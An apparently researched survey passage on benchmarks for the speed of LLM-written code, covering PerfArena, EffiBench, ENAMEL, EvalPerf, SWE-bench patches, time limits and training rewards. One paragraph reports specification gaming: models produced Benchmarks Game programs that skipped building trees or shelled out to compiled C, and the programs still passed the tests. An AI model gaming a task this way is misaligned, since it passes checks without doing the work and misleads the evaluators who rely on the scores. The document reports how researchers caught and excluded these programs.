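The models in EffiBench-X are no longer current. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer ones, finishing in November 2026. The models wrote programs in seven languages for two sets of tasks. One set has 99 LeetCode problems, chosen because people's accepted solutions to them differ widely in speed. The other has 10 heavy computations, such as simulating the planets' orbits or drawing the Mandelbrot set, from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-running comparison of programming languages. Each model had one attempt at each problem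 in each language.

The reference is the fastest correct program that any of the 13 models wrote for the same problem in the same language. For each model, the table shows the geometric mean of its correct programs' running times divided by the reference's.

| Model | LeetCode: correct | LeetCode: time | Benchmarks Game: correct | Benchmarks Game: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 1.73× | 100% | 1.52× |
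| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 1.97× | 97.1% | 1.76× |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 1.94× | 92.9% | 2.14× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1% | 2.32× | 78.6% | 3.91× |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 2.72× | 90.0% | 2.82× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 1.90× | 34.3% | 5.02× |

Even GPT-6 Astra's programs took 1.73 times as long as the reference programs on LeetCode, partly because each reference is the fastest of 13 attempts. If all 13 models were equally good and their programs varied in speed, each model would be slower on average than the fastest of the group. Every model supplied some of the reference programs, so no single model consistently finds the fastest solution.

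The gaps are smaller when each model is compared with GPT-6 Astra only on problems that both solved. On those problems, the other models' programs took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on LeetCode, and 1.20 to 3.61 times as long on the Benchmarks Game. This comparison also corrects for differences in which problems each model solves. GPT-5.4 mini has the second-lowest time on LeetCode in the full results, but it solved only 73% of the hard problems. On the LeetCode problems that both it and GPT-6 Astra solved, its programs took 1.23 times as long.

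Rua and colleagues found that models that solved more problems tended to write faster code on both sets of tasks, but neither correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran. Longer reasoning does not explain the differences in speed. GPT-6 Astra used 321 tokens per correct LeetCode solution, fewer than any other model except GPT-5.4 mini.

The LeetCode times mostly reflect constant factors, because they were measured on a few small test cases per problem, where a single call may take only microseconds. Peak memory hardly differed between models on these tests, perhaps because the language runtime itself used most of it.

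Five of the fastest programs did not do the task as intended. One Benchmarks Game task is to build a large number of binary trees and print a checksum for each group. Four programs calculated the checksums with a formula, without building any trees, which made them 22 to 262 times as fast as the fastest program that built them. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Python simulation of the planets that compiled and ran a C program, and it was 64 times as fast as the next fastest. All five programs passed the correctness tests. Rua and colleagues found them by reviewing every program that was at least twice as fast as the median, then left them out of the speed rankings.

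### What "slower" means depends on the reference

In the three-number problem from the first section, nested loops that check each triple once do about a sixth as much work as the solution shipped with HumanEval+. On a list of 2,000 numbers, though, they do 666 times as much work as the hash-set program by Qiu and colleagues. A model that wrote these loops could be rated either better than human code or hundreds of times worse, depending on which solution is the reference.

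When the EffiBench researchers applied their method to HumanEval+ and MBPP+, generated code was about as efficient as the canonical solutions and sometimes more so. Qiu and colleagues also used HumanEval problems, but they compared generated code with an expert's solutions and found a large efficiency gap. The studies used different inputs and sets of models, but the choice of reference probably explains much of the difference, since many of HumanEval's canonical solutions time out by the expert's standard.

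EffiBench-X uses solutions that a contest site has accepted, which are stronger references than typical canonical solutions because they had to meet a time limit. They did not have to be any faster than that, so matching one shows only that the code is fast enough for the contest. BigO(Bench) compares generated code with the best growth rate among the collected human solutions, a standard that is strict about algorithms but ignores constant factors.

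An expert's solution may not be measurably faster, either. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) tests whether the supposedly fast reference programs in benchmarks differ in speed from the canonical ones by a statistically significant amount. If they don't, the speed gap between a model's program and the fast reference is a poor measure of the model's ability to optimise.

PerfArena has no human reference. Rua and colleagues found no set of human solutions that covered their LeetCode problems in all seven languages. They also rejected the human programs in the Benchmarks Game because many depend on features of a particular processor and would not run unchanged on their machine. Their results show which current models write faster code, but not whether any model's code is as fast as a good programmer's.

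### Fixes to real software

Most code that models write for products in use changes a few lines in a large program rather than adding a self-contained function. The best-known test of this is SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report and the project's code. It then checks the model's patch, or set of changes, with the project's tests, which cover only correctness.

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, compared the speed of correct patches by Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max with that of the developers' own patches. (This is a different group from the one behind COFFE.) From 1,000 bug reports in SWE-bench and its newer version, SWE-bench-Live, they kept the 339 that had a single test for the bug that could run repeatedly and didn't use files or the network. Of these, 262 had at least two different correct patches. They typically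 ran each test about 16,000 times per measurement and recorded the number of instructions executed and the elapsed time.

The generated patches were about as fast as the developers'. On the 211 bugs that all four models fixed, GPT's patches executed 98.9% as many instructions, DeepSeek's 99.1%, Claude's 99.3% and Qwen's 100.7%. On the 90 of these bugs where the patches differed measurably in instruction count, the range was still 97.5% to 101.7%.

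Several features of the study bring these averages closer to 100%. Between 24% and 36% of each model's correct patches were identical to the developer's. The measured time covers the whole test, including data preparation, which takes the same time whatever the patch does. The tests are ordinary correctness tests, so they could easily miss a patch that becomes slow on large inputs. The developers were fixing bugs, not trying to make the code faster, so matching their speed is a modest achievement. Other benchmarks test whether models can make an existing project faster, and measure the speedup on inputs chosen for that purpose. Nearly matching developers' speed on bug fixes doesn't show how well models do that.

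Differences between patches were common but usually tiny. Peng, Hu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in instruction count for 110 of the 262 bugs, where chance alone would produce about 13. In the median case, the patches' instruction counts varied by 0.2% of their mean, and the largest variation was 133%.

One of the larger differences comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, where a function compares version numbers to check whether an installed package is recent enough. The developers had recently replaced the large package they used for this with a lighter one, which cut the library's loading time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. The lighter package crashed when comparing 0.12.2 with 0.12dev because it could not compare a number with a word. The developer's fix and DeepSeek's patch both removed the "dev" before comparing. Claude's patch tried the lighter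 package first and used the large one if it crashed. GPT's and Qwen's patches always used the large one.

All of these patches passed the bug's correctness test, which could not detect differences in speed. For the same number of test runs, the developer's patch took 4.0 seconds, Claude's took 5.5, and the one by GPT and Qwen took 9.2. Version numbers are always short, so no realistic input would make this constant-factor slowdown much worse, but it still undoes an optimization that the developers had made on purpose.

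Claude fixed 87% of the 339 bugs and the other three models fixed between 81% and 83%, but GPT and DeepSeek wrote the fastest patches. Peng, Hu and colleagues conclude that correctness and speed are independent abilities. That conclusion is tentative because they compared only four models and the speed differences were about 1%. However, Rua and colleagues also found little connection between correctness and speed on LeetCode problems.

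### Do newer models or requests for speed close the gap?

Llama 3.1 70B wrote a correct program for every growth-rate class of a problem 0.9% of the time when it wasn't told which growth rate to aim for, and 3.1% of the time when it was. Both rates are very low, but the increase suggests that the model can adjust its algorithm on request to some extent. After training on 20,000 human solutions with labelled growth rates, the rate fell to 1.2%.

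A general request for speed is harder to assess. Chambon and colleagues added an instruction to optimise the running time as much as possible while keeping to the required growth rate. The share of problems with a correct program in every class fell for 12 of the 14 models, and by 12% on average across all 14. A model told to write a quadratic program and also to make it as fast as possible may write a linear one, which counts as a failure on this measure, so the drop does not mean that the instruction made programs slower.

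Models may also not know when their code is slow. For human solutions in the most efficient class, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B named the growth rate correctly 75% of the time, while always answering "linear" would have been right 69% of the time. Across all classes, the model was right 64% of the time, compared with 40% for always answering "linear". It can therefore tell many fast programs from slow ones, but it still misjudges the growth rate of about a third of programs.

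Reasoning models choose the best algorithm more often, mainly because they solve more problems. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a correct program in the best class 26% of the time, compared with 47% for DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, a model of the same size trained to reason. Divided by each model's ordinary success rate, these figures become 59% and 66%, a much smaller gap.

In EffiBench-X, newer models solved many more problems than older ones, but their passing programs were not faster. The share of programs that passed rose from 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 70% for Qwen3-32B, while the average speed score of passing programs fell from 92% to 88%. The share rose from 49% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the average speed score fell from 63% to 59%. The newer models probably solved harder problems, so these small declines do not show that their code got worse.

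PerfArena gives better evidence of progress, because the leading models solve nearly all of its LeetCode problems. Among OpenAI's flagship models, GPT-5.5's programs for these problems took 2.07 times as long as the fastest program by any model, GPT-5.6 Sol's took 1.96 times as long, and GPT-6 Astra's took 1.73 times as long. Between versions 4.8 and 5.5, Claude Opus improved from 2.32 to 1.97 on LeetCode and from 3.91 to 1.76 on the Benchmarks Game. Rua and colleagues warn that these tasks and many of their fastest solutions are public, so a newer model may be reproducing an efficient program from its training data rather than generating a new one.

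## Whether efficiency benchmarks use heavy enough inputs

A benchmark can show that a model's code is slow only if the test inputs are heavy enough to make it run slowly. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this for EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury. For each of 1,538 tasks, they compared the canonical solution with a "performant implementation", a second program that should be faster. If a benchmark's tests can't show that the second program is faster, they are unlikely to show that a model has written fast code.

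The researchers ran each program 30 times and stopped any run that exceeded 300 seconds. They then compared the two sets of timings with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every timing of one program with every timing of the other and counts how often the performant program was faster. Thirty timings each make 900 pairs, so if the two programs were equally fast, the performant one should be faster in about 450. It counts as significantly faster if it is faster in about 562 or more, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

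| Benchmark | Tasks | Performant program significantly faster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 11 | 6.7% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 13.6% |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 4.3% |
| All four | 1,538 | 94 | 6.11% |

A shortage of runs can't explain these low rates. If a program's timings vary by 5% around their mean, 30 runs of each program are enough to detect a true difference of 3% or 4% about 80% of the time. Even on the 94 tasks with a significant difference, the average improvement was only 6.6% to 27.1%, far less than a better algorithm should save on a large input.

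### What "not significant" includes

The other 1,444 tasks count as non-significant, but not all of them are ties. The test only checks whether the performant program is faster, so a task is also in this group if that program is slower. Le and colleagues also included tasks where the performant program failed a test that the canonical solution passed, and tasks where any run timed out, but they don't report how many there were of either. The timeout rule can hide large differences in speed, since a task would count as non-significant even if the canonical solution ran for more than 300 seconds and the performant one finished in a second.

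The results suggest that ties were a minority. If all 1,444 pairs of programs had been equally fast, chance should have produced about 70 extra "significant" results, mostly with modest effects. But only two of the 94 significant results had a modest effect. In the other 92, the performant program won at least 663 of the 900 timing comparisons. So in most of the remaining tasks, probably either the performant program was slower, the comparison failed, or the timings were too coarse to show a difference.

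EffiBench, which supplies 65% of the tasks, is a poor fit for this comparison. Its canonical solutions are top-rated human programs from LeetCode's discussion forum, while GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the "performant" ones. According to *EffiBench*, GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct programs took 3.18 to 3.40 times as long as the canonical solutions on average, depending on the model version, and 42% to 49% of its first attempts were correct. Le and colleagues were therefore mostly testing whether a weaker program could beat a stronger one, and many of the weaker programs may have failed. The 5.6% rate is weak evidence of whether EffiBench's inputs are heavy enough.

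Leaving out EffiBench barely changes the overall result, since 38 of the remaining 538 performant programs (7.1%) were significantly faster. But the ENAMEL and EvalPerf results have a different problem, with the tests the researchers ran.

### Reading the code

To find out why so few tasks showed a significant difference, two of the researchers independently read both programs for 308 of the tasks that did not. Their judgments agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

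In 209 tasks they found a change that should plausibly make the program faster. Of these changes, 183 used a different algorithm, most often dynamic programming, which stores the answers to smaller problems and reuses them. The other 26 used a better data structure, usually a hash table in place of repeated searches through a list.

The remaining 99 tasks had no meaningful change. In 80, the second program only tidied the first, for example by renaming the variable "balance" to "b". In 15, the two programs were identical. In the last four, the second program replaced a loop with a built-in function such as "sum", which Le and colleagues treat as making no difference. The vowel-counting problem described earlier shows that this is debatable, but four tasks hardly affect the total.

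DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o then classified the other 1,136 non-significant tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled 76% of them as containing a potentially useful change and GPT-4o labeled 74%, close to the researchers' 68%.

However, reading a program doesn't prove that it is faster. A different algorithm may be worse, especially when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote it. Only tests with heavier inputs can show how many of the 209 changes save time.

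### Heavier tests from three agents

Le and colleagues built a test generator from three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first agent reads the task and the code and writes ten tests in two batches of five, choosing inputs that should make inefficient code run longer. The generator runs each batch on the canonical solution. If a test fails, the second agent reads the error log and writes a short diagnosis, which the third agent uses to correct the input or the expected output. Each batch gets up to three rounds of repair. The generator then runs all ten tests together, repairs failures for up to five rounds, and drops any test that still fails.

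The researchers tried the generator with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o on 1,345 of the non-significant tasks, leaving out the 99 with no meaningful change. The table combines these results with the hand analysis. Its third column is the number of non-significant tasks minus the number of retested tasks.

| Benchmark | Read by hand: useful change | Read by hand: no meaningful change | Tasks retested | Significant with DeepSeek's tests | Significant with GPT-4o's tests |
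|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 138 | 62 | 882 | 159 (18%) | 178 (20%) |
| ENAMEL | 18 | 15 | 138 | 86 (62%) | 82 (59%) |
| EvalPerf | 19 | 5 | 97 | 37 (38%) | 38 (39%) |
| Mercury | 34 | 17 | 228 | 41 (18%) | 44 (19%) |
| All four | 209 | 99 | 1,345 | 323 (24.01%) | 342 (25.43%) |

The new tests confirmed 94 or 102 of the 209 changes that looked useful, depending on the model. More than half remained unconfirmed, either because they did not help or because the new tests were still too light.

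The generator's design may limit how heavy its inputs are. The third agent is told to fix inputs that are likely to cause a timeout. The generator checks its tests on the canonical solution, which is usually the slower program, so the inputs that would best reveal that program's slowness are also the most likely to time out. The first agent also has to work out the right answer to a very large input, which favours repetitive inputs with obvious answers.

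One EffiBench task, for example, is to find the longest stretch of a string without a repeated character. The benchmark's own test strings have at most ten characters. The new tests include a string of 500,000 copies of "ab", for which the answer is 2. Both programs take time proportional to the string's length, but one is faster by a constant factor, which fixed overhead hid on the short strings. The new string is 20 times as long as LeetCode allows for this problem, and the generator doesn't check such limits.

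In another task, the canonical solution calls a helper function that the faster program doesn't have. The agent wrote tests for the helper, so the tests could not compare the two programs.

Le and colleagues also tried the stress-test method from COFFE, described earlier, on the same tasks. It produced 27 significant differences with DeepSeek-V3.1 and six with GPT-4o. Equally fast programs would produce about 67 by chance, so these low counts suggest that many of the comparisons failed or that the performant programs were often slower on COFFE's inputs. The results are therefore weak evidence that COFFE's inputs are too light.

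### Which tests did the researchers run?

Le and colleagues write that they used each benchmark's own tests. For ENAMEL, several details suggest that they used HumanEval's ordinary correctness tests instead.

They count 164 ENAMEL tasks, but ENAMEL keeps only 142 of HumanEval's 164 problems. They also state that the longest list in ENAMEL's tests for problem 40, the three-number problem, has six elements, which is the length of the longest example in HumanEval's description of the problem. Qiu and colleagues do not report the list sizes for this problem, but lists of six would defeat the purpose of ENAMEL's graded levels.

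ENAMEL's published results also conflict with those of Le and colleagues. In ENAMEL, 34 of HumanEval's canonical solutions exceeded the time limit, and HumanEval's solutions scored 0.455 on average, while the expert's scored 1. On the same inputs, a comparison of 30 runs should find many significant differences, but Le and colleagues found only 11. The 300-second rule could explain some of the gap, but not the list of six.

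The agents' heavier tests support the same conclusion. They revealed a significant difference on 82 or 86 of the 138 retested ENAMEL tasks, so the expert's programs are often faster when the inputs are large enough.

The evidence for EvalPerf is similar but less clear. Le and colleagues count 118 tasks, while Liu and colleagues describe 121, though a later release of the dataset might explain the difference. Le and colleagues also describe EvalPerf's fast programs as human-optimised, but Liu and colleagues took their reference programs from language models.

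The task in Le and colleagues' EvalPerf example is to count how often each number occurs in a set of lists. The canonical solution searches the whole collection again for each number, which takes about n² steps, while the faster one counts everything in a single pass. Le and colleagues report that the tests contain only small lists. But at the ten million steps per second assumed earlier, EvalPerf's doubling rule would increase the input for an n²-step program to 8,192 numbers before the next doubling exceeded the 20-second limit. A single pass over that many numbers takes about a thousandth of a second. The small lists they report are what one would expect from the ordinary correctness tests.

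The low rate for EvalPerf is also consistent with the use of ordinary tests. Only 25 tasks met EvalPerf's standard for distinguishing programs by speed with ordinary tests, compared with 121 with its own inputs. This doesn't prove that ordinary tests caused the low rate, because EvalPerf requires its sampled programs to differ in speed but does not require the canonical solution to be one of the slow ones. On some tasks, the canonical solution may already be as fast as the best reference, so even EvalPerf's own inputs would show no difference.

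Le and colleagues have published their code and timings, so other researchers can check which tests they loaded for each benchmark. Based on the paper alone, it is likely that they loaded the wrong tests for ENAMEL and plausible that they did so for EvalPerf.

### What this means for published scores

If the researchers used ordinary correctness tests, their results for ENAMEL and EvalPerf do not undermine those benchmarks' published scores. The results would show that ordinary tests are poor at detecting differences in speed, since 153 of 164 performant programs were not significantly faster on them. If the researchers used the benchmarks' intended inputs, ENAMEL has a serious problem, because its finding that 34 canonical solutions time out would be hard to reproduce.

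The criticism of EffiBench's and Mercury's inputs doesn't depend on the answer. Qiu and colleagues had already found that both benchmarks' tests were mostly random and so could miss algorithms that are slow only on special inputs. EffiBench's inputs come from generators that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for each problem. Its instructions were to vary the size and distribution of the inputs, but the test strings in the example above are at most ten characters long.

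Some of Mercury's tasks, such as the sorting problem described earlier, separate fast programs from slow ones, but an average over all 256 tasks also includes tasks where the programs hardly differ. Le and colleagues read 51 of Mercury's non-significant tasks and found no meaningful change in 17, a result that does not depend on any test. In one of those 17, the supposedly faster program only checks its conditions in a different order.

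Light inputs also hide differences between models. Le and colleagues compared programs written by three models with the canonical solutions, first on the original tests and then on the heavier ones.

| Model | Significantly faster than canonical, original tests | With DeepSeek's tests | With GPT-4o's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 (9.8%) | 680 (44.2%) | 698 (45.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 (6.2%) | 396 (25.7%) | 402 (26.1%) |
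| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 (5.2%) | 274 (17.8%) | 262 (17.0%) |

The models stay in the same order, but the gap between the first and the last grows from 70 tasks to more than 400. Similar scores on light inputs are therefore poor evidence that two models write equally fast code. The table counts only the tasks where a model's code was faster than the canonical solution, so it doesn't show how often the code was slower, or by how much.

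Large slowdowns in published results are more trustworthy than small ones. Because start-up time is part of every run, a threefold average slowdown on light inputs probably understates the difference on heavy ones. A gap of a few per cent between two models is much harder to interpret, particularly on EffiBench and Mercury, which time each program only once, according to Le and colleagues.

Similar doubts apply to benchmarks that ask models to speed up whole software projects. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the official reference patches for 740 such tasks on four types of machine. They warn that leaderboard scores can reflect unstable timings and each benchmark's scoring rules as well as code quality.

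Benchmark authors could make their scores easier to judge by publishing each task's largest input and how long a known slow program and a known fast one take to run on it. If the two times are nearly equal, the task can't show whether a model's program is slow.

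## Setting a time limit and deciding when slow code fails

Heavy inputs and careful timing can show that a program is slow, but evaluators use very different rules to decide whether a slow program should fail.

### What existing judges do

The nested loops for the three-number problem give the right answer on every list, but different judges would treat them differently.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, sets a time limit for each problem. Under ICPC's *Judging Notes*, a program that exceeds the limit on even one test gets the verdict "TIMELIMIT". The limits can be tight. In ICPC's *Time Limits for the Contest Session* (2024), which covers the Latin American contests, nine of the 12 problems allow half a second per test, and the longest limit is 5.5 seconds. Some evaluations of language models apply the same rule. *Idea First, Code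 Later* (2026) runs models' programs on official contest tests and passes a program only if every output is right and the program stays within the time and memory limits.

HumanEval sets no time limit for most of its problems, so the nested loops pass. In ENAMEL, a timeout on the larger inputs lowers only the efficiency score, and the program still counts as correct in pass@k. Qiu and colleagues report that HumanEval's canonical solutions have a pass@1 of 0.908 but an efficiency score of 0.455. Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a specification for contest problems, allows a similar split through "scoring problems", in which an accepted program also receives points.

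*CASET* (Mehta and Aryan, 2024) describes the strictest rule, used in a grader for introductory programming courses, where a teacher may require a particular algorithm, such as binary search. The grader runs ordinary tests, then traces the program's execution on inputs of different lengths, fits several curves to the results and picks the one with the smallest error. If that curve's growth rate is not the required one, the program is "graded as a wrong solution", even if all its outputs were right. A teacher who required n² steps for the three-number problem could therefore fail the nested loops using lists of fewer than 100 numbers, even though the loops finish almost at once on lists that short. Read literally, the rule would also fail a program that was faster than required.

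### How a limit and an input size decide the verdict

Suppose the time limit is 20 times what the hash-set program takes on the same list, and the list contains no zero-sum triple. On n numbers, the nested loops take (n−2)/3 times as many steps as the hash-set program. If all steps take the same time, the loops reach the limit at n = 62, where they check 37,820 triples and the hash-set program checks 1,891 pairs. With 63 numbers, the loops exceed the limit and fail.

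If a hash-set step takes five times as long as a plain step, the ratio of running times is (n−2)/15, and the loops pass on lists of up to 302 numbers. The table shows the longest list each program can handle under three limits. The last two columns are for the solution shipped with HumanEval+, which tries every triple in every order.

| Limit, as a multiple of the hash-set time | Nested loops, equal step costs | Nested loops, hash step 5× | HumanEval+ solution, equal step costs | HumanEval+ solution, hash step 5× |
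|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | none | 3 |
| 20 | 62 | 302 | 8 | 48 |
| 100 | 302 | 1,502 | 48 | 248 |

The nested loops and the HumanEval+ solution have the same growth rate, but if each step takes the same time in both, only one of them passes the 20-fold limit on a list of 20 numbers.

Start-up time would shift these thresholds in practice. At ten million steps per second, the hash-set program needs 0.2 milliseconds for 62 numbers, while Python takes ten milliseconds or more to start. If the harness includes start-up in its timing, the 20-fold limit is over 200 milliseconds, and the nested loops pass on up to 248 numbers instead of 62.

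A time limit doesn't catch slow code if the test inputs are too small. He and colleagues show this with an AtCoder problem that has two size parameters. In the tests from AceCoder, a method in which a language model writes each input together with its output, neither parameter exceeds 5, so almost any program that finishes will meet any reasonable limit. Another method's tests for the same problem go up to 100,000. Large inputs can also fail to expose slow code if they lack the right structure, as in the cow problem from Deng and colleagues.

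### When a limit rejects a sound program

The effect of a limit in seconds also depends on the programming language and the machine. Suppose the limit is two seconds and Python runs ten million plain steps or two million hash-set steps per second. The Python hash-set program can handle lists of up to 2,828 numbers. If C++ is 50 times as fast as Python, the nested-loop program written in C++ can handle lists of up to 1,818 numbers.

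The test list must have at least 1,819 numbers to reject the worse algorithm, written as loops in C++, and at most 2,828 to accept the better one, a hash-set program in Python. If other work halves the machine's speed, the Python program can handle only 2,000 numbers, so only lists of 1,819 to 2,000 numbers give the intended results whether the machine is busy or idle. If C++ were 100 times as fast as Python, no list length would work in both conditions.

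Setting a separate time limit for each language solves part of the problem. An evaluator can base each limit on a reference solution written in that language and timed on the same machine, so that programs get more time on a slower machine. This doesn't help if the machine becomes busy only after the reference solution has finished. The evaluator can guard against that by rerunning programs that time out, which takes little extra computing time.

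A timeout is also weak evidence of a bad algorithm. The hash-set program, at the speeds assumed above, would count as inefficient on an input of 4,473 numbers under the five-second rule in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*. Yet no known algorithm for this problem has a substantially lower growth rate.

A program that times out may also be wrong. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) reran programs that had timed out, with time limits 100 times as long. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test, so they were correct but slow. For programs that still timed out, the researchers used a language model to judge correctness and reviewed the cases where its repeated judgments disagreed. Across both steps, they reclassified 5% to 32% of the original timeouts as wrong.

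The label can depend on which error a judge considers first. A program that is too slow on one test and wrong on another doesn't have to receive the time-limit verdict under ICPC's rule. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* ranks timeouts above wrong answers, so it would record the same program as slow.

Inferring the growth rate can also lead to false rejections. When Mehta and Aryan tested a merge sort written with loops, the error of the quadratic curve was only about 10% larger than that of the correct curve, which grows as n log n. A little noise could have made the quadratic curve fit better, and a student's correct merge sort would then have failed. A quadratic curve with its n² term set to zero is a straight line, so the best quadratic fit is never worse than the best linear one. If a teacher includes both curves, choosing the one with the smallest error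 will tend to classify linear programs as quadratic. The method is also slow. Tracing bubble sort on 100 lists of fewer than 100 items took two hours.

Tests in contest datasets often reject correct programs, but time limits may not be the main cause. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, the five sets of tests rejected between 14.1% and 46.3% of correct submissions, and the researchers say invalid inputs are often the cause. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, their own tests rejected 1.2% of correct programs with the inputs designed to cause timeouts and 1.3% without them. Such inputs therefore need not reject many correct programs if they are valid.

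### Whether speed is part of the specification

The case for failing slow code is strongest when the task states a limit. Li and colleagues explain that solving a contest problem includes finding an algorithm fast enough for the stated input sizes, which often rules out the naive approach. A benchmark that accepts a slow program counts the problem as solved even though the hardest part may be missing.

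A time limit two or five times as long as the contest's would still reject the slowest programs and leave room for error, since a dataset can't reproduce the contest's judgment. The AtCoder audit described earlier excluded time-limit failures partly for that reason.

Slow code also wastes its users' time and money. Qiu and colleagues argue that efficiency matters in real applications for throughput, response time and energy use. At the speeds assumed above, a service that checked a thousand lists of 2,000 numbers every day would need 37 hours of processor time a day with the nested loops, and 17 minutes with the hash set. More capable models may not solve this by themselves. *Beyond Passing Tests* tested 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code.

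The processor time depends on the length of the lists, however. If the same service checked lists of 20 numbers, the nested loops would use about a tenth of a second a day. An evaluator who doesn't know how long the lists will be can't tell which calculation applies.

The main argument against failing slow code is that whether a program counts as correct would depend on the input length the evaluator happened to choose. HumanEval's problem 40, for example, sets no maximum list length, and any program will exceed a two-second limit if the list is long enough. The hash-set program fails at 2,829 numbers.

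A time limit relative to a reference solution avoids this difficulty but creates another, because the reference then determines how fast the code must be. By ENAMEL's standard, 34 of HumanEval's canonical solutions are too slow. It is hard to argue that the tasks required a speed that so many of their own supplied answers don't reach. Qiu and colleagues try to avoid unusual test inputs when an ambiguous description leaves it unclear whether they are allowed. When a description doesn't mention size, it is also unclear whether very large inputs are allowed. This matters less in ENAMEL, where timeouts on those inputs affect only the efficiency score.

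A hidden speed requirement also penalises a program for breaking a rule its author couldn't have known about. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can write programs to check the work of AI agents, counts a rejection as the checker's error if the public task requirements don't justify it. By that principle, a checker should not reject the nested loops for exceeding a time limit that the task never mentioned.

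Supporters of speed tests can reply that a good programmer avoids waste without being told to, and that mentioning speed made little difference in one experiment. When Qiu and colleagues asked for "the most efficient algorithm", Llama 3 70B's efficiency score went from 0.421 to 0.418 and Mixtral 8x22B's from 0.408 to 0.426. So the models probably didn't score low because they misunderstood the task. But both models date from 2024, and the result shows what they could do, which doesn't settle whether the task required fast code.

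The last objection is that simple code can be worth more than fast code. The HumanEval+ solution for counting 7s has five lines, and the expert's has 43. For the examples in the problem description (n = 50, 78 and 79), the simple program checks at most 79 numbers, while the expert's first builds a table with 2,860 entries. By a rough count of steps, the simple program does less work until n reaches about 18,000. The simple program is also much easier for a colleague to check. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, an earlier survey that included industry workshops found that practitioners prioritize maintainability and readability.

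Models may also find naive algorithms easier to write correctly, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. In ENAMEL, GPT-4 solved more problems than GPT-4 Turbo (pass@1 of 0.831 against 0.796) but had a slightly lower efficiency score (0.454 against 0.470). These small differences between two models are weak evidence, but Zheng and colleagues also found more wrong answers on hard problems when they trained models with stricter speed requirements.

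Fast code can be simple, though. For the list-rotation problem, the HumanEval+ solution has six lines and the expert's much faster one has nine. For the three-number problem, they have six and ten lines. A rule that allowed slow code when it was more readable would allow these slow solutions too, even though they are only slightly easier to read.

Little research examines how often speed and readability conflict. *Beyond Passing Tests* reviewed 628 studies, and only 70 of them measured any aspect of code quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came with no information about correctness. The review's own tests score correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separately. It states that code that no longer works has not improved, even if it is better in other respects. That supports putting correctness first, but it doesn't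 settle whether a slow program "works", because a task can require speed.

### Stated limits, implied scale and neither

Sorting tasks by their requirements for speed and input size resolves much of the disagreement over whether slow code should fail. If a task specifies input bounds and a time limit, a program that exceeds the limit on a valid input should fail. Evaluators should still report timeouts separately from wrong answers and rerun borderline cases.

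Some tasks give no time limit but do indicate how large an input a program must handle. The Codeforces problem described in the first section allows strings of up to 100,000 letters, and an evaluator could use that bound to choose a time limit even if a dataset had lost the original two-second one. At ten million steps per second, a program that takes n steps on a string of n letters would process the longest string in a hundredth of a second, while one that takes n² steps would need about 17 minutes. Any limit between 1 and 100 seconds would separate the two programs, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the original limit exactly.

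Some programs fall between a clear pass and a clear fail. Li and colleagues print a Python solution to this problem that AlphaCode wrote and that they call correct. It removes letters one at a time from the front of two lists, and each removal makes Python shift all the remaining items. On two identical strings of 100,000 letters, this takes about ten billion shifts. Python moves the items in bulk, so the work takes two to eight seconds at 10 to 40 gigabytes per second. The program would probably exceed the contest's limit on that input, but it would pass with a limit of ten seconds. If the original limit is unknown, "borderline" is a fairer verdict than pass or fail.

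A task can also imply a growth rate by naming a method. The MBPP task described earlier requires merge sort, so a program that uses bubble sort doesn't meet the requirement, however short the lists are. A check like CASET's suits such tasks if a person reviews the borderline cases.

Most HumanEval problems don't give a limit or indicate scale. For these, a slow program that gives right answers should count as correct, with its speed reported separately. Speed can be reported as a score relative to an expert's solution, but users might find it more helpful to know the largest input a program can handle in a fixed time. At the speeds assumed here, the program with nested loops can handle 494 numbers in two seconds, and the one with the hash set can handle 2,828. Someone whose lists never exceed 50 numbers could safely choose the simpler program.

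## What happens when speed enters the training reward

An evaluator can report correctness and speed separately, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each program. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several programs for the same problem and compares each program's reward with the group's average. It then makes the model more likely to write programs that scored above the average and less likely to write those that scored below it.

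Suppose a model writes 16 programs and four pass, one fast and three slow. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25. Each passing program's reward is 0.75 above that, so training reinforces the fast program and each slow one equally. If all 16 pass, every reward equals the average and the group has no effect on training, even if some programs take a hundred times as long as others.

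In the example, the three slow programs together get three times as much reinforcement as the one fast program, even though the reward doesn't favour slowness itself. If a model is more likely to write a correct program when it uses a slow method, training can make slow methods more common.

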